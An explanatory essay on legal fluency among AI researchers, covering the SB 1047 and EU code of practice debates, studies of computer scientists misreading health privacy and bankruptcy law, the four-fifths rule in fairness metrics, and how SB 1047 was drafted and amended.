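# How AI researchers understand law and the making of law

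## What legal fluency means and which legal terms it requires

Legal fluency is the ability to say correctly what a legal text or procedure does, and to discuss it competently with lawyers, without practising law. Machine learning and AI safety researchers have been directly involved in making AI law since about 2023. Some have helped to propose bills, many have signed open letters for or against them, and a few have chaired the groups that drafted official codes. They are included in these debates because they know how AI systems work, but much of what they say in public is about what a bill requires, whom it covers, and what happens to a company that breaks it.

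A mid-2024 dispute over a California AI bill illustrates legal fluency. The startup accelerator Y Combinator organised a letter claiming that under the bill developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as the newsletter Transformer reported in *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng raised the same fear more carefully in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, writing that perjury could bring jail time but that intent to lie mattered. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, replied to Y Combinator in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) that perjury requires a knowing falsehood, so a wrong prediction would not count. The disagreement was about what a person must know or intend to commit perjury, an element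 of the offence that law students learn early to look for but that a computer scientist has no particular reason to know exists.

The bill was SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The other main episode is the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that companies may use to show that they meet duties in the EU's AI Act. Experts drafted it in 2024 and 2025, and researchers chaired some of the working groups.

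Researchers became involved in law and lawmaking because lawmakers needed technical detail. *Techies Wanted*, an essay urging people with technical training to work on AI policy, notes that President Biden's executive order on AI told agencies to write guidelines for safe models without settling what the guidelines should contain. SB 1047, it adds, left companies to devise their own safety policies. The essay also describes an influential policymaker who did not know that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) takes a small fraction of the original computing power. After learning this, the policymaker came to support restricting the open release of some models. The story is second-hand and the essay is a recruitment pitch, but academic work also suggests gaps in technical knowledge. In *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), an interview study on public-sector AI, participants thought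 that policymakers had an incomplete understanding of the technology. Mansi and Riedl (2024), in *Recognizing Lawyers as AI Creators and Intermediaries in Contestability*, cite research in which lawyers expected an "explainable" AI tool to support its conclusions with citations and relevant facts, which many high-performing systems cannot do.

### Talking law without practising it

Sociologists of science have a theory of this kind of fluency. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) distinguishes contributory expertise from interactional expertise. People with contributory expertise know enough to contribute to a field's work, while those with interactional expertise know enough to "interact interestingly with participants" and analyse what they do. A reviewer in American Scientist described interactional expertise as talking the talk without being able to walk the walk.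 In law, the people with contributory expertise draft statutes, argue cases and advise clients.

"Interact interestingly" is a low standard, and Collins and Evans (2015) raised it in *Expertise Revisited I*. They define interactional expertise as command of a field's spoken language, including its tacit knowledge, which people acquire by spending a long time among specialists. Their main example is Collins himself, who spent years with gravitational-wave physicists. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, whose detectors are four kilometres long. Barish held that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the necessary level, and that the extra length would supply the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of getting more light into the instrument. It had not, and the big detectors would need it. Collins then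 asked whether some noise could depend on the configuration. Barish agreed that it could, but he called this technical noise and no fundamental obstacle. Collins could not have built the detectors, but he knew enough to find the question on which the argument depended.

A fluent researcher would have to do the same with a legal text. When told that developers must submit safety plans under penalty of perjury, someone without legal training may think that a mistake leads to jail, while a fluent reader asks what state of mind the offence requires. When told that a bill covers "developers", the fluent reader checks how the bill defines the term and whether the speaker is working from the current version.

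Collins and Evans suggest a thought experiment for anyone unsure of their own expertise: could you pass for a specialist in conversation if the judges kept to the technical substance? They concede that the answer will mostly be no. Collins did pass such a test as a physicist, but only after nearly a decade of immersion, and the rules excluded mathematical questions. A useful next question is what would give you away, and whether that weakness undermines the particular claims you are making. A researcher who comments on one clause of one bill does not need to know property law, but does need to know what perjury means if the clause is about perjury.

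Specialists also know which texts to take seriously. Collins and Evans give the example of a 1996 paper by Joseph Weber, one of the first physicists to claim to have detected gravitational waves. Others in the field ignored the paper, but an outsider relying on the published literature could not have known to do the same. Machine learning researchers once had a similar problem with law. According to *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), a critique of research on interpretable models, machine learning papers that mentioned the EU's supposed "right to explanation" cited a single article written for their own field, while scholars were still disputing what the law meant and whether it created such a right. The critique adds that one article on algorithmic fairness was also treated as an uncontested authority, partly because of "a general ignorance of policy in machine learning circles".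 The critique was published well before the fights over SB 1047, so it is better evidence of what researchers knew about law then than of what they know now.

Scholars disagree about how much immersion interactional expertise requires. Plaisance and Kennedy wanted a broader definition that would include anyone able to interact productively with specialists. Collins and Evans refused, because people who follow a clear exposition often feel that they understand a subject when they do not. Their example is the parents who blamed the MMR vaccine for autism, who were deeply engaged and had every reason to care but could not tell a credible paper from a cranky one. By that standard, carefully reading a bill and a law firm's summary would not make anyone fluent. But Collins and Evans also accept that interactional expertise comes in degrees, and a modest degree seems sufficient for describing a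 single provision, as long as the person knows the limits of their expertise.

Not everyone needs legal fluency. Collins and Evans argued in 2002 that two groups can combine their expertise even if only one of them speaks the other's language, and that this group is then responsible for combining it properly. After the Chernobyl disaster, government scientists in Cumbria needed to learn enough about hill farming to absorb what the sheep farmers knew about their flocks and land. They seemed reluctant to, and the farmers' knowledge went unused. In AI lawmaking, a legislator's legal staff could learn the language of AI research just as well as a researcher could learn the language of law. A computer scientist's ignorance of law becomes a problem only when he or she makes legal claims without help.

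### Which documents bind

Readers first need to know whether a document is a bill or a statute. A bill is a proposal that has no legal force until it completes the legislative process, normally with the signature of a governor or president, and its text can change several times before then. SB 1047 never became law, so the disputes about it concerned duties that never took effect. A statute is a bill that has become law, and it binds everyone it covers. Only a constitution outranks a statute, except that in the United States a valid federal statute also overrides a conflicting state one.

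Statutes often leave details to an agency. An agency rule is as binding as a statute if the legislature gave the agency power to make it and the agency followed the required procedure. A court can strike the rule down if either condition fails. An executive order, such as Biden's, is a president's instruction to agencies, and it affects companies mainly through what those agencies then do. Guidance ranks lower than rules and explains how an agency or standards body understands the law or what it considers good practice. A company may generally depart from guidance without breaking the law. Voluntary commitments rank lowest. They include the safety pledges that leading AI companies made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. A company that drops one mostly risks embarrassment, though regulators can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception.

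The difference between a voluntary commitment and a legal duty matters to the arguments over SB 1047. The machine learning researcher Bengio (2024) supported the bill partly because it would turn voluntary commitments into legal ones, which would put competitors on an equal footing and stop companies from evaluating themselves. Wiener told critics that the large laboratories had already promised to do the testing that the bill required. That was a fair point about the content of the duty, but making it law could still have mattered to them. A company can reinterpret or quietly drop its own pledge, but under a statute somebody else decides whether the company complied and can take it to court.

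A weak instrument can also gain force when a stronger one refers to it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his *Guide to SB 1047* that the bill's final text said developers "shall consider" guidance from federal bodies such as NIST, the US standards agency. This would have required developers to take the guidance into account, though not to follow it. Similarly, no company has to sign the EU code, but the AI Act gives it a recognised role in showing compliance.

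### Rules, standards and what courts do with them

A legal duty can take the form of a rule, such as a speed limit, which fixes the answer in advance, or a standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", which leaves the answer to later judgment. SB 1047 had both. It used a rule to decide whether a newly trained model was covered, which required more than 10^26 computing operations in training, at a cost of more than $100 million. For safety, the final version held developers to a standard of reasonable care, meaning the care that a sensible firm would take in the circumstances.

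Standards fit new cases better than rules do, but they are less predictable. Opponents of SB 1047 raised both problems. Y Combinator objected that a fixed compute threshold might not track the risks of future models. Ng objected to "reasonable" because a developer could take precautions that seemed sensible at the time, and a jury could condemn them years later, after opinion had changed. He described quite accurately how courts decide what is reasonable, through case law, jury instructions and the facts, but he thought this was a bad way to treat developers. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argues instead that reasonable care provides more legal certainty because it has hundreds of years of precedent behind it. Both sides have a point, since the concept is familiar but courts had built up no comparable body of decisions about releasing a frontier model,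 which was the case that worried Ng.

Legislatures usually address a rigid rule by letting an agency update it. The mid-2024 version of SB 1047 gave a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, some power to change the compute thresholds. Ng disliked that too, because unelected officials would hold the power.

Drafters cannot foresee every situation, so courts fill the gaps. A judge starts with the words and any definitions, reads the provision so that it fits with those around it, and may then turn to the law's purpose, the legislative record and earlier decisions on similar language. The EU's Court of Justice gives purpose particular weight. In American criminal cases, any remaining doubt should favour the defendant. When a law sets a standard, courts decide most of what it requires. In a well-known 1932 American case, a federal appeals court held tugboats responsible for barges lost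 in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up the weather forecast. No statute required radios, and most of the industry did without them. The court treated industry custom as relevant but not decisive. An AI developer therefore cannot assume that a safeguard is optional just because no statute mentions it.

The consequences of a breach depend on whether the liability is civil or criminal. Civil liability means paying damages or a penalty, or obeying a court order. Whoever sues (an injured person, or an official such as a state attorney general) normally has to show only that the breach is more likely than not. Criminal liability can mean prison. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and serious offences usually require a guilty state of mind such as knowledge or intent. Negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, requires neither knowledge nor intent.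 Ng confused civil and criminal liability when he imagined an "aggressive prosecutor" convicting a developer because a jury found its precautions unreasonable. Wiener said the bill imposed criminal liability only on people who intentionally lied to the government. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that he dropped the perjury penalty anyway in August 2024, and Brookings describes its replacement as the state's ordinary civil liability for lying in official documents.

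Lawyers also sort laws by when they apply. Mansi and Riedl explain the terms using medical technology. *Ex ante* law applies before a product reaches users, as when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a device, and *ex post* law assigns fault after harm, as in a malpractice suit. The two can interact, as they did under earlier FDA regulations, when Class III approval could shield a company from some liability claims. Judging a company's legal position therefore requires looking at both the approval rules and the lawsuits.

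### Misreadings, fair readings and disagreements

Public arguments about a bill tend to mix misreadings, defensible readings of unclear text, and disagreements about policy or likely enforcement. A misreading contradicts the text or settled law. Opponents of SB 1047 said that developers would have to guarantee that no use of a model could cause catastrophe, but the bill at that point required "reasonable assurance" and expressly said that this did not mean full certainty. A defensible reading is one that a competent lawyer might share. The Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li said that the bill's "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI, and the wording then limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control in one place but applied it to "a covered model" without limit in another. Disagreements about policy or likely enforcement are not about what the text means. Ng thinks that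 the law should regulate applications of AI instead of the technology, and some critics feared that an ambitious prosecutor would abuse the perjury clause. Most of these examples come from Brookings, which separates them in much the same way.

Policy disagreements need their own category because they call for a different kind of standing. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) divide public decisions about technology into a technical phase, where only relevant expertise or experience earns a hearing, and a political phase, where having a stake is enough. Applied to a bill, this means that a computer scientist's opinion on what a clause does deserves only as much weight as their grasp of law warrants, but they have as much right as anyone to say whether the bill is wise, and may know more than most. Collins and colleagues also warn against presenting a political aim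 as a technical finding. Their example is the campaign against sinking the Brent Spar oil rig at sea, which all sides in the technical debate eventually agreed would have been the ecologically sounder option. They suggest that the campaign's real aim may have been to keep the sea pure, which is legitimate but not a technical matter. People who dislike a bill may likewise be tempted to present their dislike as a fact about one of its clauses.

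Sorting real statements takes some charity. Ng wrote that a highly placed lawyer in the California government had also found SB 1047 hard to understand. That is hearsay, but the final amendments did add the missing limit to the shutdown clause, and it seems harsh to accuse someone of misreading a sentence that its drafters then had to fix.

Legal fluency also requires attention to dates, since a claim that was true of a bill in May can be false by July. In a letter written to correct other people's errors, Wiener said on 1 July 2024 that his bill let the attorney general sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then occurred. According to Brookings, the bill still let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred, and a later amendment requested by the AI company Anthropic removed that power. If Brookings is right about the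 earlier text, Wiener misdescribed his own bill.

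## How engineers and lawyers read the same rule

Many of the legal mistakes in the SB 1047 debate came from people who wanted the bill to pass or fail, so it is hard to tell which were honest. Experiments avoid some of that problem. Researchers at North Carolina State University and the University of Michigan gave a legal text and a task to computer science students who had no stake in the answer. The students did badly. When they worked alone, their usual mistake was to approve designs that fell short of the law, which is not the mistake the SB 1047 debate might suggest.

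### What counts as an answer

Antón and Swire, a professor of software engineering and a professor of law, use *Palsgraf*, a famous American accident case, to compare the two professions. A railroad employee helped a man onto a train that was pulling out of the station. The man dropped a package, which turned out to contain fireworks. They exploded and knocked over scales at the far end of the platform, which injured a woman. The court had to decide whether the railroad was liable to her.

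An engineer, they suggest, would look for the components that failed. The railroad had not enforced its policy against boarding a moving train, and it had not secured the scales. The engineer would conclude that the railroad is liable because both failures made the system less safe. A good law student would write several pages on whether the passenger was negligent, whether the employee broke a safety statute by helping him, and whether that statute had exceptions. The student would also discuss whether anyone could have foreseen harm from a dropped package, and whether the drop was the "proximate cause" of the injury, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count. The student would then explain why the case was a close one. The judges ruled four to three for the railroad, contrary to the engineer's conclusion.

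The engineer went straight from "something was unsafe" to "the railroad must pay". Y Combinator's warning about jail similarly skipped the question of intent. Lawyers learn to look for the missing step because the other side will. As Antón and Swire put it, an engineer's product works if it runs to specification, while a lawyer's works if "our lawyers beat their lawyers". So a lawyer who reads a duty also wants to know who can enforce it and what they would have to prove, which the sentence that creates the duty may not say.

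Professors Swire and Antón have argued for years about the word "reasonable". Swire helped to draft the privacy rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, in 1999 and 2000. The word appears in the rule more than 30 times, and Antón objects that nobody can test for it. The rule also requires organisations to document a changed policy "promptly". An engineer can check whether something happened within 24 hours or five milliseconds, but not whether it happened promptly. That is a defect in a software specification, because two programmers could build different systems and both claim to have followed it.

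Swire answers that the rule covers almost a fifth of the US economy and was not updated for more than a decade. Detailed technical instructions, he argues, would have been wrong for many of the organisations covered and would have become more outdated each year. The health department can add guidance as circumstances change, and courts can decide what was reasonable in a particular case. Antón accepts this argument for "reasonable", which the drafters left open on purpose, but not for "promptly", which she and Swire describe as an accident that an engineer involved in the drafting could have prevented. She has a point, since many laws set deadlines in hours or days.

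Lawyers can also underestimate how much work a short phrase can require. Many privacy laws require "data minimisation", for example. Antón and Swire cite an estimate that implementing it in one system might take 50 requirements and 100 tests, because somebody has to decide, field by field, which data the organisation needs.

Readers of legal texts have to distinguish deliberate ambiguity from careless ambiguity. In *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements*, Massey, Rutledge and colleagues gave 17 technologists and policy analysts in a graduate privacy course a section of the US rules on electronic health records. In 50 minutes, the participants found an average of 33 ambiguities in 104 lines. One passage required software to let a user "electronically record, modify, and retrieve" a patient's vital signs. Grammatically, "electronically" could apply to all three verbs,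 but the government presumably did not want software to change the vital signs themselves. Neither the technologists nor the policy analysts agreed strongly among themselves about which passages were ambiguous, or how.

The count is probably high because the participants were looking for ambiguities and had a list of six types to guide them. A lawyer would dismiss many of these ambiguities because only one reading makes sense. The researchers recognised this distinction but did not try to measure it, because doing so takes legal knowledge they could not assume the participants had.

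### Judging software against a health privacy rule

*Assessing the Accuracy of Legal Implementation Readiness Decisions*, an earlier paper by Massey, Smith and colleagues, tested whether computer scientists could tell if planned software would comply with a regulation. The researchers recruited 32 computer science graduate students who had taken or were taking a software engineering course. The students had attended nearly four hours of lectures on software requirements and compliance, and received a short tutorial on the day. Each then had 45 minutes to judge 31 requirements, brief statements of what a health record system should do.

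The legal text was 45 C.F.R. § 164.312, the section of the HIPAA regulations on technical safeguards such as access controls and activity logs. It is short, and the researchers chose it partly because it should have suited engineers. The students had a table that matched each requirement with the relevant subsections, so they did not have to find the law themselves. They had to decide whether each requirement met or exceeded its legal obligations. If it did, programmers could build it.

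In the tutorial's worked example, the regulation requires an organisation to give each user a unique name or number "for identifying and tracking user identity". Software that lets users change their own IDs fails this requirement, because two people could end up with the same ID. Suppose an engineer adds the words "so long as the user ID remains unique". Two people can then no longer hold the same ID at the same time, and the problem seems to be solved.

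The amended requirement keeps IDs unique on any given day but defeats their purpose, which is to track users over time. If a nurse changes her ID from "ames1" to "ames2", the requirement lets a new employee take "ames1". The activity log would then contain one ID that refers to two people, and an investigator could not tell from the ID alone which of them opened a patient's file. A reader can see this problem without knowing any case law, but does have to ask what the ID is for.

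Three of the researchers, one of them with a law degree, acted as the experts. They judged the requirements separately and then met for an hour to resolve their disagreements. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict. The experts scored 0.517 before their meeting, which is moderate agreement, while the students scored 0.079, barely better than chance.

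The researchers then compared the students' majority view with the experts' final answers. Its sensitivity, the share of compliant requirements it approved, was 0.875, and its specificity, the share of deficient requirements it rejected, was 0.20. With 31 requirements, those rates imply that the experts approved 16 and rejected 15, and that the student majority approved 14 of the 16 compliant requirements and 12 of the 15 deficient ones. Overall, the majority agreed with the experts on 54.8% of the requirements, according to Massey's doctoral thesis, *Legal Requirements Metrics for Compliance Analysis*. Approving every requirement would have produced 51.6% agreement.

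Massey repeated the experiment with 34 new students, who did slightly better but made the same kind of mistake. He then gave the materials to 14 students from a more advanced course, several of whom had worked as software engineers. They took the materials home for 48 hours, then met to agree on answers as a group. The group was much more cautious, rejecting 12 of the 15 deficient requirements but also 11 of the 16 compliant ones. The number of correct answers was the same as in the first experiment.

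| Who judged | Compliant requirements approved (of 16) | Deficient requirements rejected (of 15) | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 students, majority view | 14 | 3 | 54.8% |
| 34 students, majority view | 15 | 5 | 64.5% |
| 14 students, group discussion | 5 | 12 | 54.8% |

Discussion may not have caused the caution. The moderator opened debate on a requirement by asking someone who objected to it to explain why, and any requirement without unanimous support counted as deficient. The group failed to agree on only seven requirements, and a majority vote would have approved just one of those, so the unanimity rule had little effect. But the students already had more negative views than the earlier groups before the discussion began. They were further along in their studies and had just had a week of lectures on legal compliance, which may have taught them to worry about the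 law without teaching them which worries were justified.

The experts' answers are also open to question. They initially disagreed about 12 of the 31 requirements. One of these required the system to log every new employee account. Two experts approved it, but the third argued that the regulation's broad language about recording "activity" also covered failed attempts to create an account, and the other two changed their answers. A student who approved that requirement was wrong according to the final answer, but so were two of the three experts at first.

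The researchers reported making a legal mistake of their own during the study. The regulation labels some safeguards "addressable", and when a student asked what this meant, they replied that the general concept had to be present but that engineers could choose some of the details. Under the definition in another section of HIPAA, an organisation that decides an addressable safeguard is not reasonable and appropriate for its system may use an equivalent or explain why it needs none. The researchers had specialised in HIPAA for years but still described the rule as stricter than it was, because an ordinary-looking word was defined elsewhere.

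Massey and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to simple features of the text, such as the numbers of words, cross-references and exceptions. The model correctly classified 10 of the 16 compliant requirements and 12 of the 15 deficient ones, which was better than any of the student groups did. However, it had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to the experts' answers on this same small set. A simpler algorithm that used the same features did no better than chance.

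### Turning a bankruptcy statute into software

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked fifteen teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a web tool that would question a debtor and give advice. Nine teams had only computer scientists, five working alone and four in pairs. The other six paired a computer scientist with a second- or third-year law student who had some professional legal experience. The researchers recorded the whole process, collecting more than 100 hours of screen recordings, conversations and code. These records can show more about how a reader went wrong than a yes-or-no judgment can.

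Bankruptcy normally releases people from their debts, but the excerpt listed three exceptions. A debtor still owes debts from fraud and similar wrongdoing, as well as child support and alimony. Student loans also survive, unless repaying them would impose an "undue hardship" on the debtor and any dependents. Nobody disputes these rules, or that courts consider each debt separately. A person might escape a medical bill, still owe child support, and have to show undue hardship to escape a student loan.

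The meaning of "undue hardship" is less settled. Most federal appeals courts use the *Brunner* test, which requires debtors to show that they could not keep up a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this would probably last for much of the repayment period, and that they had tried in good faith to repay. The other courts use a more lenient test that considers all the circumstances.

Only two of the fifteen tools gave correct and complete advice about the three kinds of debt, which were the undisputed part of the law. One of the nine computer science teams built the first, and one of the six mixed teams built the second.

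Several computer science teams concluded that a person could escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan or going back to school. Both partners in one pair found this odd. One said that it "doesn't seem right" but that it seemed to be what the text said, and they carried on. A lawyer would take such an absurd result as a reason to reread the provision. Other teams thought that anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy at all. The computer scientists' errors therefore made the law far too lenient in some cases and far too harsh in others.

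The computer scientists' research habits explain some of this. They spent a median of seven minutes looking up the law, against 31 for the law students. They often searched for a single word or phrase without mentioning bankruptcy. One participant looked up "dependents" and got the definition from tax law. Two teams looked up "undue hardship" and copied a definition from disability law, even though it was about employers. Three other teams found the *Brunner* test but left it out of their tools because they thought being faithful to the law meant sticking to the words of the statute. In all, six of the nine tools simply asked users whether repayment would be an undue hardship, which is the question users would have come to the tool to answer.

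The computer scientists also used their own knowledge to guess what users would understand. One pair did not know some of the terms in the fraud provision, so they wrote nine questions to help users work out whether they had committed fraud. A law student on another team thought such questions unnecessary, since people ordered by a court to pay restitution generally know it.

The teams that made the law too strict were mostly those with a law student. All six law students recognised that "undue hardship" was ambiguous, but most of them believed that software needed sharp categories, and five of the six mixed teams tightened the standard to get them. Many replaced the "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have released people above that line from their loans. One tool asked whether the user would be unable to afford food, water or basic necessities, but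 judges have also allowed debtors a little money for recreation, such as watching television or keeping a pet. The sixth mixed team referred the user to a lawyer. Only one computer science team made the law stricter, and its tool ignored the hardship exception altogether.

These law students read the statute correctly and knew roughly what courts did, but they made the law harsher when they turned a standard into a rule. Escher and colleagues note that this conversion could also make a law more lenient, and they call for more research on whether it usually makes laws harsher. Opponents of SB 1047 who said it demanded a guarantee of safety also overstated a standard, but they were arguing against the bill, and the bankruptcy experiment cannot show whether they made an honest mistake.

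Adding a law student did not fix the basic errors because the partners divided the work without sharing what they knew. The law students researched the statute and produced an outline or flowchart, and the computer scientists coded from it. Many outlines did not make clear when the questions should stop or what to do about a person with several kinds of debt. One law student said that a "yes" to the first question ended the matter, but the computer scientist thought this meant the tool should go on to the second. On another team, the law student noticed the tool skipping a question. The computer scientist replied that any problem must be in the written questions, and the team left the tool unchanged. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing the finished tool.

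On the successful mixed team, the law student read out passages from court decisions and the computer scientist asked about them. The law student also asked how the code worked, and eventually wrote the instructions in a form close to a program, with separate advice for each kind of debt. On the successful computer science team, one partner assumed that the provisions depended on one another. The other looked up the citation, found an explanation by a consumer law charity, and persuaded the first partner to drop the assumption.

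Few of the computer scientists suspected that anything was wrong with their tools. Sixteen of the 19 were willing to put their tool on a public legal advice website, as were four of the six law students. Fifteen of the computer scientists also said that court clerks with no legal training could use the tool to decide real cases, but none of the law students agreed. The two computer scientists who had discussed the law at length with their partners both said no. One belonged to the successful mixed team. The other had worked on a tool that was still wrong, so the discussion seems to have made this person more careful about using the tool without making the tool correct. These are only two people, but their answers fit the worry that those who know least about a law may also be the least able to notice when a tool gets it wrong.

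All of these experiments used students, and Escher and colleagues had only six mixed teams. The tasks took hours or days instead of months, and the laws concerned health privacy and bankruptcy, not AI. The participants were also doing compliance work, whereas someone who writes an open letter about a bill can spend weeks on it, consult a lawyer and choose which clauses to discuss, but may also have a side to defend. The error rates should therefore not be applied to public debate about AI law. The habits are more likely to carry over, particularly looking up a legal term as if it were an ordinary word and assuming that the text contains everything the reader needs.

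### How the four-fifths rule became a fairness metric

Researchers with more time and experience have made a similar mistake in published work on algorithmic fairness. US employment law prohibits some hiring practices that disadvantage a protected group even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as a quick way to spot possible cases. An agency calculates the employer's selection rate for applicants from each racial, ethnic or sex group and compares it with the highest group's rate. If a group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest, the agency will generally treat the gap as evidence of a problem. The rule has exceptions, for example when the numbers are very small.

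Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) explain in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that a court needs much more than this. The claimant has to choose a suitable population for comparison. For a firefighting job in Brooklyn, that could be the people of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Some claims have failed because the population was too broad. The claimant then needs a suitable statistical test, and valid tests sometimes disagree. There must also be a causal link between the employer's practice and the gap. Even then, the employer can argue that the practice serves a genuine business need, and the outcome may depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative was available.

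Fairness researchers reduced all of this to one ratio. Take the rate at which the minority group receives a good outcome, such as a job offer, and divide it by the rate for the majority group:

Pr(good outcome | minority) ÷ Pr(good outcome | majority)

If the result is 0.8 or less, the data set "has disparate impact".

Watkins and colleagues trace how the legal rule became this formula. The formula defines disparate impact as a gap that agencies would treat as evidence of it, and leaves out the choice of population, the causal link and the employer's defence. It also replaces selection for a job with any good outcome, so people could apply the ratio in areas that the employment rule never covered. Finally, it puts everyone into one of two groups and compares the minority with the majority, instead of with the group that has the highest rate.

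A made-up employer shows how much the last two changes matter. It hires from three ethnic groups, and group A is the majority.

| Group | Applicants | Hired | Selection rate | Share of the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (majority) | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 60% |
| B | 200 | 100 | 50% | 100% |
| C | 100 | 26 | 26% | 52% |

The four-fifths rule compares each group with the one that has the highest rate, here group B, and both A and C fall well below the 80% line. The fairness metric combines B and C into a single minority group, with 126 hires from 300 applicants, a rate of 42%. Dividing 42% by the majority's 30% gives 1.4, so the metric shows no disparate impact. Combining the groups hides group C's rate, which is the lowest of the three. Even a direct comparison of C with A gives about 0.87, which also passes.

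The ratio also doesn't reflect how many people applied. Suppose a small firm hires five of ten men and three of ten women. The ratio is 0.6, which the metric treats as disparate impact, but giving one man's job to a woman would have made the rates equal. Under Fisher's exact test, one of the tests that courts accept, the gap isn't statistically significant, because chance alone would produce one at least this large about 65% of the time. Now suppose a firm with 2,000 applicants of each sex hires 50% of the men and 42% of the women. The ratio is 0.84, so the firm passes, although a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a million times. Courts give more weight to statistical significance than to the four-fifths rule, so the second firm faces more legal risk.

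The result can depend on whether the analyst counts hires or rejections. If an employer hires 98% of male applicants and 90% of female applicants, the ratio of women's hiring rate to men's is 0.92, which is close to parity. But the employer rejects 2% of the men and 10% of the women, so women are five times as likely to be rejected.

Watkins and colleagues call the metric "irrelevant" to a court's finding. That seems a little strong, because a low ratio could still prompt someone to run a proper test. They set aside how regulators use the four-fifths rule, but an employer that expects agency scrutiny has good reason to calculate the agency's own version of the ratio. The metric may also be useful to researchers, if they do not mistake it for a legal conclusion. But popular fairness toolkits now include it, so a developer can get a number labelled "disparate impact" without having read the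 rule behind it.

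## How researchers helped write and amend state AI bills

A bill changes while people are arguing about it, unlike the fixed text that the students in these experiments worked from. The California Legislature amended SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), eight times between 20 March and 3 July 2024, and made more amendments in August. A researcher who wanted to change a clause had to know its current wording and who could change it at that point.

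In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author and can propose changes at most stages. Policy committees examine the bill's substance, and an appropriations committee examines its cost. Each can refuse to pass the bill unless the author accepts amendments, which committee staff usually work out with the author before the hearing. Any member can propose amendments on the floor. The bill then goes through the same process in the other house. If that house changes it, the first house votes on whether to accept the changes. The governor can sign or veto the bill but cannot edit it.

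| Date in 2024 | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | Passed |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | Passed |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0, with amendments |
| 21 May | Senate floor | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy Committee | 8–0, with amendments |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1, with amendments |
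| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | Passed, with amendments |
| 28 August | Assembly floor | Passed |
| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes | Passed |
| 29 September | Governor Newsom vetoes the bill | |

The vote counts come from LegiScan's *Votes*, a copy of the legislature's record. Published counts of the two final votes differ slightly, but the bill passed each house by about three to one.

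The public sessions were short. According to CalMatters (2024), a news organisation that tracks the legislature, the two Assembly policy committees spent a combined 97 minutes on the bill. The Senate spent four minutes on it in May and two in August. Most of the work on the text seems to have happened beforehand, in meetings, letters, and the written analyses that committee staff prepare for members.

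### The sponsors and the first draft

At first, people could influence the bill without knowing anything about legislation. The blog Astral Codex Ten tells of a woman who was asked to explain AI risk to Scott Wiener, a state senator. She hadn't realised that states had senators, and she worked out her pitch in the car on the way to his office. A few months later, she heard that he had taken it to heart. The blog also quotes a New York Times report that Wiener attended "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where young researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology.

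In September 2023, Wiener published an intent bill, which states what a legislator plans to do but creates no duties. This helped him find sponsors. In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that proposes a bill and helps the author develop and promote it. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) named three sponsors of SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

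The first group is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group founded by the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks. Encode Justice was a youth organisation that campaigned on AI and later recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union to support the bill. Economic Security California Action, a progressive non-profit, wanted the public to share in the benefits of AI. The blog Astral Codex Ten credits it with the idea for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who could not afford to train large models. CalCompute had little to do with catastrophic risk, and the blog's guess is that the groups agreed to combine their wish lists.

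It is less clear who did the legal drafting. Attorneys in the Office of Legislative Counsel put California bills into legal form, often starting from language that an author or sponsor provides. The committee analyses name the sponsors but not the people who wrote the original clauses. Astral Codex Ten offers a guess that the Center for AI Safety supplied "much-needed technical expertise". This is plausible, but the blog was relying on anonymous supporters of the bill.

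The sponsors answered questions about the bill's wording. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) asked about a clause that excluded harms that would have been about as easy to cause without the AI model. The bill's author and sponsors said they meant to exclude information that people could find elsewhere, such as online. The clause was much broader than that, so the committee rewrote it. The committee's staff also rewrote much of the rest of the bill and included the marked-up text at the end of their analysis. By July, complaints about the sponsors' drafting were often about language that legislative staff had written.

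### What the committees found in the text

The Senate Judiciary Committee had to explain to its members why the bill measured models by computing power. Wiener answered that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing power used to train it, although performance on any single task is harder to predict. The largest models at the time had used about 10^25 operations. Tests had found warning signs in them but no hazardous capabilities, so it seemed prudent to test models trained with ten times as much. Wiener's answer reads as though a technical adviser had helped with it.

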